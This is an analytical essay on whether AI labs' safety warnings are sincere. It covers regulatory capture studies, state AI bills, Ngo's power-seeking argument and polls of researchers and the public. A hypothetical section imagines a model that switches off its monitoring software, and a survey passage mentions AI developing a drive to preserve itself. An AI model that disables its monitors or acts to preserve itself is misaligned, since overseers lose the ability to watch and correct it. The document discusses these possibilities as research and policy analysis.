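*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as industry influence on policymakers that results in policy against the public interest. The term usually brings to mind a narrower case, in which a large company welcomes strict rules because they will ruin its smaller rivals. By the paper's definition, a lab can lobby for a good law without engaging in capture, while getting a good law weakened may count as capture even if no competitor suffers.

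The researchers interviewed 17 experts, or in one case a small group, for 40 to 60 minutes each in January and February 2024. Two were current or former congressional staff, five worked in academia or research, and ten came from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, four of them in Europe. The researchers deliberately did not approach anyone working for a company that develops general-purpose AI, so the interviews contain outsiders' impressions of what the industry wants.

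Most of these experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy, although many were concerned about the industry's level of influence. The majority feared rules that were too weak, or no rules at all. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and one of them said barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts described agenda-setting, which means steering discussion towards some problems and away from others. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, and ten mentioned influence over academics.

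Two earlier episodes fit their concerns. Altman asked the US Senate in May 2023 to create an agency that would license powerful models. A month later, Time reported that OpenAI had privately lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI Act, in part by arguing that its general-purpose systems shouldn't automatically count as high-risk. Wei and colleagues found that many companies support regulation much less in private than in public.

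SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, soon provided a clearer test. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to follow a written safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors, and the state could have sued them over serious harm. If the labs were using fear to get rules that only large companies could afford, they should have favored this bill.

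OpenAI opposed the bill, saying such matters belonged to the federal government and that the bill could drive engineers out of the state. Google and Meta opposed it too. Anthropic asked for changes, including a limit on the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. After the legislature made many of these changes, Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. Musk backed the bill, as did more than 100 current and former employees of the leading labs. Newsom vetoed it that September.

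| Law or bill | Main demands | OpenAI | Anthropic | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Safety plans, shutdown, audits, liability | Opposed | Cautiously favourable once amended | Vetoed |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Published safety policies, incident reports, some whistleblower protection | Did not endorse | Endorsed | Law |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Published safety policies, incident reports within 72 hours | Welcomed the final version | Welcomed the final version | Law, in effect from January 2027 |

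The record is strong evidence against Sacks's theory as applied to OpenAI, Google and Meta, which fought the strictest of these measures, but it is more ambiguous about Anthropic. The company said that SB 53 would formalise practices that it and other labs already followed. One of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed had described this as a motive for large companies, which can force rivals to match their existing practices by having them written into law, at no cost to themselves. But a rule that suits Anthropic can also be good for the public, and SB 53 exempted the smallest developers from its main duties.

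Support also grew as the rules got lighter. The maximum fine for a violation of SB 53 is $1 million, about a millionth of Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in September 2026. New York's legislature originally approved fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations of the RAISE Act, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the maximum down to $3 million before signing it. A company that sincerely feared extinction might still prefer a modest law that could pass to a strict one that would fail, but a company that wanted to appear responsible at little cost would also choose the modest law.

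OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 is harder to explain. It belatedly supported California's auditing bill, and so accepted one of the demands in SB 1047, though Bores says the company had tried to weaken or defeat such proposals. According to Ghaffary, some AI companies have also called for a watchdog like Finra, which polices American stockbrokers and is funded by its members. Such a watchdog could have the expertise that legislators lack, but it would depend on the companies it was supposed to restrain.

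Anthropic took a clearer risk in June 2025, when Amodei publicly opposed a proposal in Congress to ban state AI laws for ten years. The administration and most of the industry wanted the ban. The labs have also delayed training runs and let in outside evaluators, which is further evidence that they mean their warnings, although the companies chose the terms in each case.

A study of news coverage also suggests that companies seldom resist regulation by talking about extinction. *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, a June 2026 conference paper by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, analysed 100 articles, 75 of them Reuters reports published around three international AI summits and the negotiation of the EU's AI Act. It found arguments that served to justify regulatory capture in 49 articles and sorted those arguments into 11 types. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation (16% of all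 articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15%). The risk of extinction was not among the 11 types.

Their definition of capture is very broad and includes breaking copyright and privacy law. Two people labeled each article independently and at first chose identical labels for only 21 of the 100, though they later settled their differences by discussion. The articles also end in March 2025, well before the alarm of 2026. Still, these committed critics of the industry were looking for the stories companies tell to get their way, and they mostly found the ordinary language of business lobbying.

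Wei and colleagues add that some people who accuse others of regulatory capture have interests of their own, including LeCun and the investor Marc Andreessen. Meta, where LeCun worked, gave away its models and would have been held responsible for them under stricter rules. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that lawyers, hospitals and media companies might also capture a regulator, since they may want rules that protect them from AI. It adds that the process of capture "need not be a corrupt one".

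### Whether the warnings distract people

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the psychological part of the claim that warnings about catastrophe distract people from AI's immediate harms. In three experiments published in 2025, more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which concerned participants more throughout.

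Politicians may behave differently, because they have to choose which bills to spend time on. The first global AI safety summit, held by the British government in November 2023, concentrated on the most advanced models. More than 100 trade unions, charities and experts complained in an open letter that it had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. This is a fair example of the agenda-setting Wei's experts described. But a government can evidently address both present harms and catastrophic risk. Several American states have since passed laws on deepfakes, chatbots' treatment of children and other present harms, in some cases in the same session as a law on catastrophic risk.

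The hostility between the two groups of critics may have done more damage than the warnings. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) recalls a talk in which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said he had once thought AI ethics and AI safety were more or less the same thing, and then discovered that the two communities "despise each other". Both want outsiders to be able to inspect the labs' models, and a company that wanted to avoid inspection would welcome their fighting.

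### Beliefs that are sincere and profitable

A simple process could make most of these explanations true together, though people often argue as if only one could be. Suppose 100 talented researchers all sincerely believe that AI might kill everyone. Fifty conclude that nobody should build it, and the other fifty conclude that careful people should build it first. Investors can fund only the second fifty, because the first fifty aren't starting companies. Ten years later, everyone who runs a lab is sincere and also believes something that happens to justify running a lab, even though nobody has lied or changed their mind.

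A lab's policy team that believes in the danger will probably propose rules based on the lab's own safety practices, because it knows them and has found them workable. The rules give the lab an advantage over less careful competitors, and the team feels, perhaps correctly, that it has made the world safer. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that bans on Sunday alcohol sales had the support of both Baptists, who thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally when the shops were shut. Andreessen has used the comparison to dismiss the labs' warnings, but the same person at a frontier lab can believe in the danger and also benefit from the rules, and the danger may still be real.

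That a warning benefits the person who gives it is therefore only a reason to look for better evidence, such as how the labs respond to a proposed law that would clearly hurt them. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of advanced AI. It would be very hard to accuse a company of marketing if it fought hard for such a law. Opposing the law wouldn't prove insincerity, though, because a sincere person in the second group of researchers would oppose it too.

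### Ngo's argument about structural power-seeking

Richard Ngo argued in a 2024 personal essay, *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, that outsiders have good reason to be suspicious even of people who are completely sincere. He was working at OpenAI at the time. His argument has three premises.

1. The AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that greatly increase its power.
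2. The world has strong defences against people who seem to be gaining power, whatever their reasons.
3. Strategies that depend on gaining power will become riskier as AI becomes more important.

As evidence for the first premise, Ngo says that the community raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, tries to shape the values of AI systems, prefers to hire and fund people who share its concerns, keeps some research and models secret, and recruits students, some of them still at school. He doesn't call its members selfish or these actions wrong, since nobody achieves anything without some power. But he thinks the community does more of this than most other advocacy groups, because it judges actions by their results, feels unusually responsible and short of time, and draws on a small elite with similar motives.

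Christiano's career illustrates Ngo's point. He went from OpenAI to Anthropic's trust, a government job and the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. People who share his fears find it reassuring that someone like him keeps getting these posts, while others will see the same small circle filling one position after another.

Readers of the essay disputed this premise. One doubted that the community seeks power more than the Sierra Club or the Fabian Society does, and thought the comparison rested on impressions. Ngo answered that he had said "most" groups, not all, and admitted that he wasn't sure. Others said there was no single community, because its factions disagree and some refuse to fund one another. Ngo compared this to an Episcopalian who insists that he has nothing in common with Baptists, because differences that seem huge to members look small to outsiders. He has a point, but his claim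 becomes hard to disprove if it relies on a distant view, since any group looks unified from far enough away.

Under the second premise, good intentions don't help because people often invent noble reasons after the fact for taking power. A sensible observer therefore pays more attention to who ends up with power than to the reasons given. Ngo's examples of the resulting backlash include anger at labs for not releasing their models, criticism of billionaires' donations, conspiratorial journalism, and the accelerationist movement. One reader replied that asking a government to restrain AI companies gives the person asking hardly any power. Ngo thought it often does give them power, because many proposals would make safety experts the judges of which models are allowed.

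Several readers were struck that Ngo, an OpenAI employee, was accusing other people of seeking power. One observed that much of what he described was people trying to stop him and his colleagues from acquiring more power than any company in history. Ngo replied that everyone already expects companies to seek power, and he added a note about his employer to the essay. His job doesn't make the argument wrong, but the objection changes how it applies to the labs. Campaigners who want to limit what anyone can build and labs that want to build first both gain influence if they succeed, but the labs would also own the technology.

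Ngo supports the third premise by pointing out that control of AI will be worth more as AI improves. People who built up money and contacts early may become very powerful, but politicians, generals and billionaires who are extremely good at power struggles will also compete for control. The Pentagon's fight with Anthropic two years later looks like an early example of this competition.

Ngo concludes that the community should work on legitimacy by informing the public and designing ways to keep power from becoming too concentrated. He thinks it should care more about whether decision-makers are competent than about whether they already fear AI. He also wants its members to stop thinking that it is their job to ensure that everything goes well, because anyone who must guarantee an outcome will want to control everybody who could spoil it. One critic replied that legitimacy and competence won't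 be enough, and that it will be necessary to have something closer to "our" people in power. Ngo was warning about this attitude, but it follows naturally from believing that catastrophe is likely and that most officials won't act in time.

A later reviewer of the essay thought Ngo's facts were right but his advice was almost useless. The reviewer argued that in the United States any issue that becomes important enough becomes partisan, so the safety community would have faced a backlash however modestly it had behaved. The events of 2026 only partly support this. Trump and his advisers rejected a slowdown, but after Coxon resigned, both Republicans such as Anna Paulina Luna and Democrats such as Casar called on Congress to act.

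## How far insiders and outsiders disagree, and why

Ngo predicted that people would distrust a group that gathers power, however good its intentions. Polls from the autumn of 2026 mostly support this prediction in the case of the labs' leaders. But researchers and the public agree on more than the public debate suggests, and the measured gap between them varies widely with who counts as an insider and what the pollster asks.

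### AI researchers and the public

The largest comparison is *What are AI researchers worried about?* by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London. It analysed answers from 4,260 people who had posted AI papers online between 2020 and early 2024. The team had invited 99,516 authors in June and July 2024, so only about 4% of those invited appear in the results, and people with strong opinions may have been keener to reply. The team copied several questions from British surveys of 2023 to compare the answers.

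| View | AI researchers, 2024 | UK public, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's benefits outweigh or equal its risks | 87% | 57% |
| AI's risks outweigh its benefits | 9% | 28% |
| AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives | Under 1% | 36% |
| Companies should need creators' explicit permission to train AI on their work | 47% in universities, 43% in industry | 37% |

The researchers worked in 92 countries and the public were all British, so small differences between them mean little. The figures in the last row can also mislead, because a quarter of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of the researchers. Excluding those answers, about half of the public and about half of the university researchers wanted explicit permission.

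The two groups differ far more about AI's benefits than about its harms. Asked to choose from a list of harms, both put disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime at the top. Many of the researchers, who build or study AI for a living, also shared complaints common among the labs' critics. Most thought the technology industry had too much say in setting priorities for AI research, and two-thirds thought the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects.

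The Pew Research Center found a similar pattern in the United States. In a comparison published in April 2025, 56% of the 1,013 AI experts it surveyed expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, but only 17% of the public did. But both groups wanted more regulation, and more than half of each had little or no confidence that American companies would develop AI responsibly.

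People can be optimistic about AI and still see its dangers. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Bao, Calice and Brossard in which 41% of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. The public were more likely than the scientists to be sceptical or to have no clear view.

### Whom the public trusts

A third of American adults have confidence in technology company leaders to act in the public's best interests, according to Pew Research Center's *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (2026). Pew asked 1,754 people in November. *One in three Americans has confidence in tech company leaders, Pew finds* (2026) reports that 4% had a great deal of confidence, 29% a fair amount, 45% little and 22% none. More people had confidence in journalists (52%) and the military (75%), and about as many had confidence in elected officials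 (32%).

Most Americans trust scientists to act in the public interest (Kikuchi, 2026, *Americans' confidence in scientists*). Researchers at AI labs therefore belong to a trusted profession but work for executives whom people don't trust, so a poll about the executives can't show what people think of the researchers.

Answers are a little harsher when the question is about AI companies in particular. In September, 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac University that they had little or no trust in the leaders of those companies, according to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic news report. In Britain, 59% have an unfavourable opinion of AI companies, compared with 52% for arms manufacturers and 64% for social media companies, according to TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*.

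These figures do not represent world opinion. Gallup found more optimism than concern about AI across 37 countries, though worry was high in the West (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*).

Many Americans evidently distrust the labs and want the government to restrain them, but don't expect it to succeed. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September that Americans tend to want companies and the government to manage AI together, and doubt that companies would do it responsibly alone. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards. But four months earlier, CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* found that two-thirds expected government policy to fail at this sort of task.

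### What lab staff think

Most surveys of "AI researchers" provide little information about people at frontier labs, because they sample people who publish papers, most of whom work elsewhere. In the University College London survey, 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations. The rest worked in government or in industry, which covers any company that uses AI, so very few may have come from frontier labs.

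Pew's 2025 report comes slightly closer to comparing insiders with outsiders, because it separated its experts by employer. About six in ten of those at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with about four in ten at private companies. That difference is substantial, but many experts in the industry also distrust the companies.

Two older surveys are useful mainly as history. For one, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers in autumn 2019, before ChatGPT existed and soon after OpenAI stopped being purely a nonprofit. The researchers trusted scientific organisations most to shape AI in the public interest. They had moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and trusted OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft more than the others. Researchers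 working in the United States rated their trust in its military at an average of 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 1.56 among the American public.

In *New Survey* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 51 experts from labs, universities and civil society about 50 safety practices that labs might adopt, such as outside audits and pausing development if a model showed sufficiently dangerous capabilities. A majority supported each practice except one. On a scale from −2 to 2, lab experts had the highest average agreement (1.54) and academics the lowest (1.16). However, the researchers had chosen people who specialised in such questions, and the lab experts' agreement did not commit their employers to anything.

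The 2025 interviews by Field and colleagues give the clearest contrast between lab staff and academics, though both groups were small. Most lab researchers saw a fairly clear path from existing models to AI that could do AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One professor said scepticism is part of academic culture: "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough." More sceptical participants pointed out that labs answer to investors who reward big promises, rather than to reviewers looking for mistakes.

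In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were worried that future AI might threaten human survival. On this subject, the public may be closer to Anthropic's staff than to many computer science professors. One lab researcher told Field and colleagues it was ironic that academics seemed less aware of the issue than many politicians and members of the public.

### Intentions and results

Employees can see how hard their colleagues try, whereas outsiders mostly see what the company releases and who profits. The psychologists Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich reported in 2004 that people give more weight to good intentions when they judge themselves than when they judge others. A lab employee may judge her own team in the same way she judges herself.

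But outsiders also judge the labs' intentions. When CBS News asked in May 2026 why AI companies encourage people to use AI, large majorities said the companies wanted to gain more power and replace human workers. Smaller majorities said they wanted to advance science and medicine and make tasks easier. Many people must therefore have chosen both kinds of motive. They seem to believe that the labs' leaders are sincere about finding cures, but suspect that this is not their main aim.

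Even complete proof of good intentions might not help the labs much. IPS Journal's *Tech's own goal* argues that people trust a technology when they believe it is safe, benefits society and is controlled by responsible institutions. It compares AI with genetically modified food, which about 88% of scientists in one survey thought was safe. Only 37% of Americans agreed in 2014, and 27% in 2020. The comparison isn't exact, because many of the scientists who know AI best are warning people about it, but it suggests that a lab could show that its researchers are competent and still not be trusted.

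People's opinions of the companies also seem to depend on what the companies have sold them. For *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026), the consultancy Veleonis surveyed 1,566 registered voters in May. Voters viewed Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft positively by an average of 20 points, and viewed Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI negatively by 20 to 42 points. Google owns a frontier lab, so people don't condemn every company that builds frontier AI. They may like Google for its search engine. Even so, only 10% named Google as their first choice for developing AI responsibly, and 59% chose none of the eight companies or weren't sure. Veleonis sells advice on public opinion and so benefits from finding a trust problem, but its results are broadly in line with Pew's.

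### Information outsiders don't have

Lab staff use models before anyone else and read internal test results, which could explain why so many of them expect rapid progress. Field and colleagues' participants thought this difference in access would grow. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer about models that can do AI research, half expected labs to keep them for internal use, and only a fifth expected labs to release them to the public.

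Secret knowledge is a much weaker explanation for why insiders trust their own companies. People who resign still remember what they learned, so if that knowledge justified confidence in a lab, they should remain confident after leaving. Coxon, Zarkesh and Kokotajlo did not. People who leave on good terms rarely publish open letters, so these three aren't typical, but they lost confidence despite having much of the information that outsiders lack.

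Secrecy can cause distrust even when the secret is harmless. Suppose a lab has tested a model thoroughly and found nothing wrong, but won't publish the tests because they would help a competitor. Its employees know the model passed, but outsiders can't tell whether the lab is hiding a failure.

### Like-minded company

The people Field et al. interviewed said their colleagues tended to think as they did. Believers in very powerful AI also tend to move to the labs, so insiders and outsiders could each become more certain without learning anything new.

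*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), an earlier survey of 111 AI experts, found two clusters of belief. Some experts saw AI as a controllable tool that people can switch off if it misbehaves. Others saw it as a potentially uncontrollable agent that might develop a drive to preserve itself. The least worried respondents knew least about ideas from safety research. About 63% of all respondents knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the argument that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like power and survival.

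Field concluded that better explanations of such ideas might change minds. He may be right, but people may also study safety because they are already worried. His sample included only about ten safety researchers. They knew somewhat less than the others about difficult topics in ordinary machine learning, so each side could argue that the other lacked relevant knowledge.

The British polling has the same problem of cause and effect. Daily AI users were the only group in which more people viewed AI companies favourably (41%) than unfavourably (34%), while 76% of people who never use AI viewed them unfavourably. Using AI may make people like the companies, but people who dislike the companies may also avoid their products.

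### Interests on every side

Lab employees have shares, careers and friendships at stake, and the experiments on self-serving bias suggest that these can affect sincere judgements. Critics have interests too. Universities compete with the labs for talent and attention, campaign groups need donors, and journalists need readers. *Young People Hate AI CEOs* (Wilkins, 2026) covered a poll of Americans aged 18 to 34 in which 69% said they didn't trust Sam Altman to act responsibly on AI. The pollsters had asked about trust, and the word "hate" came from the headline.

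The interests of people who run surveys may also shape their work. O'Donovan and colleagues object that an organisation focused on extinction ran an earlier survey that asked researchers how likely extinction was. They study public participation in science, and they conclude that there should be more public dialogue about AI. These interests don't make either survey wrong, but they are a reason to check the questions in both.

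Opinions sometimes follow employers closely, as with Pew's finding on confidence in companies. But in the University College London survey, researchers in industry were almost as likely as academics to say that companies should need explicit permission for training data, a rule that could cost their employers a great deal of money. People's interests seem to influence whom they trust more than which rules they support, although two surveys are thin evidence for that.

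### Different questions

Much of the measured disagreement comes from people answering different questions. Only about 3% of the researchers O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed named existential risk when asked for their biggest worry about AI. Yet Field reports that in a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, about 40% gave at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. The surveys were less than a year apart, and both sampled people who publish AI research.

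These results are compatible, because someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe may still worry more about disinformation, which is already happening. O'Donovan and colleagues also counted "alignment and control" (4%), "advanced AI" (2%) and "disempowerment" (1%) separately from existential risk. Including them would roughly triple the figure in the paper's summary, to about 10%, or a little less if some answers fell into more than one category.

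The public's answers vary in the same way. In October 2026, 33% of Americans said there was a high risk that AI would cause human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Far more saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers (73%) or eliminating many jobs (65%). These figures support both a campaigner's claim that a third of the country fears extinction and a sceptic's claim that people worry more about other things.

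Insiders and outsiders also answer different questions about the labs. A pollster may ask whether tech leaders will act in the public's best interests, without comparing them with anyone else. An Anthropic employee who defends her company is usually asking whether the world would be better off if it left the frontier to its rivals. The two sides may therefore disagree about the labs without contradicting each other. The employee could think her company should exist even if nobody should trust any of the companies very much. An outsider who considers Anthropic the most careful lab could still object that nobody chose it.

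### Two readings of a delayed model

A hypothetical case shows what it would take to settle a disagreement about motives. A lab plans to release a model on 1 March and to sell shares to the public on 10 April. On 20 February it announces an eight-week delay to the release because its testers found that the model sometimes switches off the software that monitors it.

An employee watched the testers report the fault and heard the sales team argue against waiting. To her, the company has made a very convincing sacrifice by giving up two months of revenue just as investors are studying its accounts.

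A critic suspects that the model was late anyway. Announcing the delay makes the company look responsible and its technology look powerful. A scandal in March could have ruined the share sale, and the founders will have their money by the time the delay ends.

The cost of the delay doesn't by itself show whether the lab is acting out of concern for safety or self-interest. Suppose the lab is worth $500 billion and loses $300 million in revenue by waiting. If looking careful raises its share price by just 1%, its owners gain $5 billion, so even a selfish company might choose to wait. Other evidence is better for telling the two motives apart.

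| Observation | Fits the employee's reading | Fits the critic's reading |
|---|---|---|
| State of the model in February | Ready, with customers expecting it | Already weeks behind schedule |
| Who could verify the fault | Outside evaluators, who also tested the repair | Only the company's staff |
| What ends the delay | Passing a test that the lab described in advance | A date that happens to fall after the share sale |
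| A rival releases a better model on 20 March | The lab keeps waiting | The lab suddenly declares the fault fixed |
| A similar fault appears a year later | The lab delays again | The lab releases on time |

The rival's release is especially informative because it makes caution bad for the share sale. Until then, safety and money both favoured waiting.

The employee and the critic may still disagree after seeing good evidence. Say she is 80% sure that safety was the main reason and he is 20% sure. They agree that a lab acting for safety would have an 80% chance of keeping the delay after the rival moved, and a lab acting for the share sale a 30% chance. If the lab keeps the delay, the rules of probability imply that her confidence should rise to about 91% and his to 40%. Both would have reasoned correctly, but he would still think safety probably wasn't the main reason.

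Now outside evaluators confirm that they saw the fault before the announcement. If that confirmation is three times as likely on her reading as on his, and doesn't depend on whether the rival moved, his confidence in her reading rises to 67% and hers to 97%. He needs two good pieces of evidence to be persuaded, and the second is available only if the lab gave the evaluators access. The lab may also have had mixed reasons for waiting. The testers could have been sincere while the executives agreed to wait because the timing suited them.

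Anthropic's actual delay came after its shares began trading, so the critic's version would need changing. Its staff still owned shares and could sell more later, but the company was no longer trying to attract buyers for its initial public offering.

### Where the groups agree

Some insiders, including Carlsmith and Amodei, share the critics' unease about private companies making these decisions. Among the critics, Zarkesh, Gebru and Torres accept that people at the labs mean what they say, so they would gain little from more proof of sincerity.

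Insiders and outsiders also agree a good deal about the speed of development. In October, AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reported that 64% held that view. In the Quinnipiac poll, which offered more choices, 47% wanted to slow the development of powerful AI while people assess its safety, 30% wanted to pause it, 14% wanted to keep the present pace and 5% wanted to go faster. The nearly 1,400 lab employees who asked Washington for ways to pace AI research are closer to the majority who want to slow or pause development than to the White House.

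The public also accepts part of the labs' case for carrying on. In the same poll, 69% thought it important for the United States to keep competing with China on AI, although 81% put safety ahead of staying in the lead. Many people hold both views, as Amodei does, but disagree with him about whether he is the right person to weigh competition against safety.
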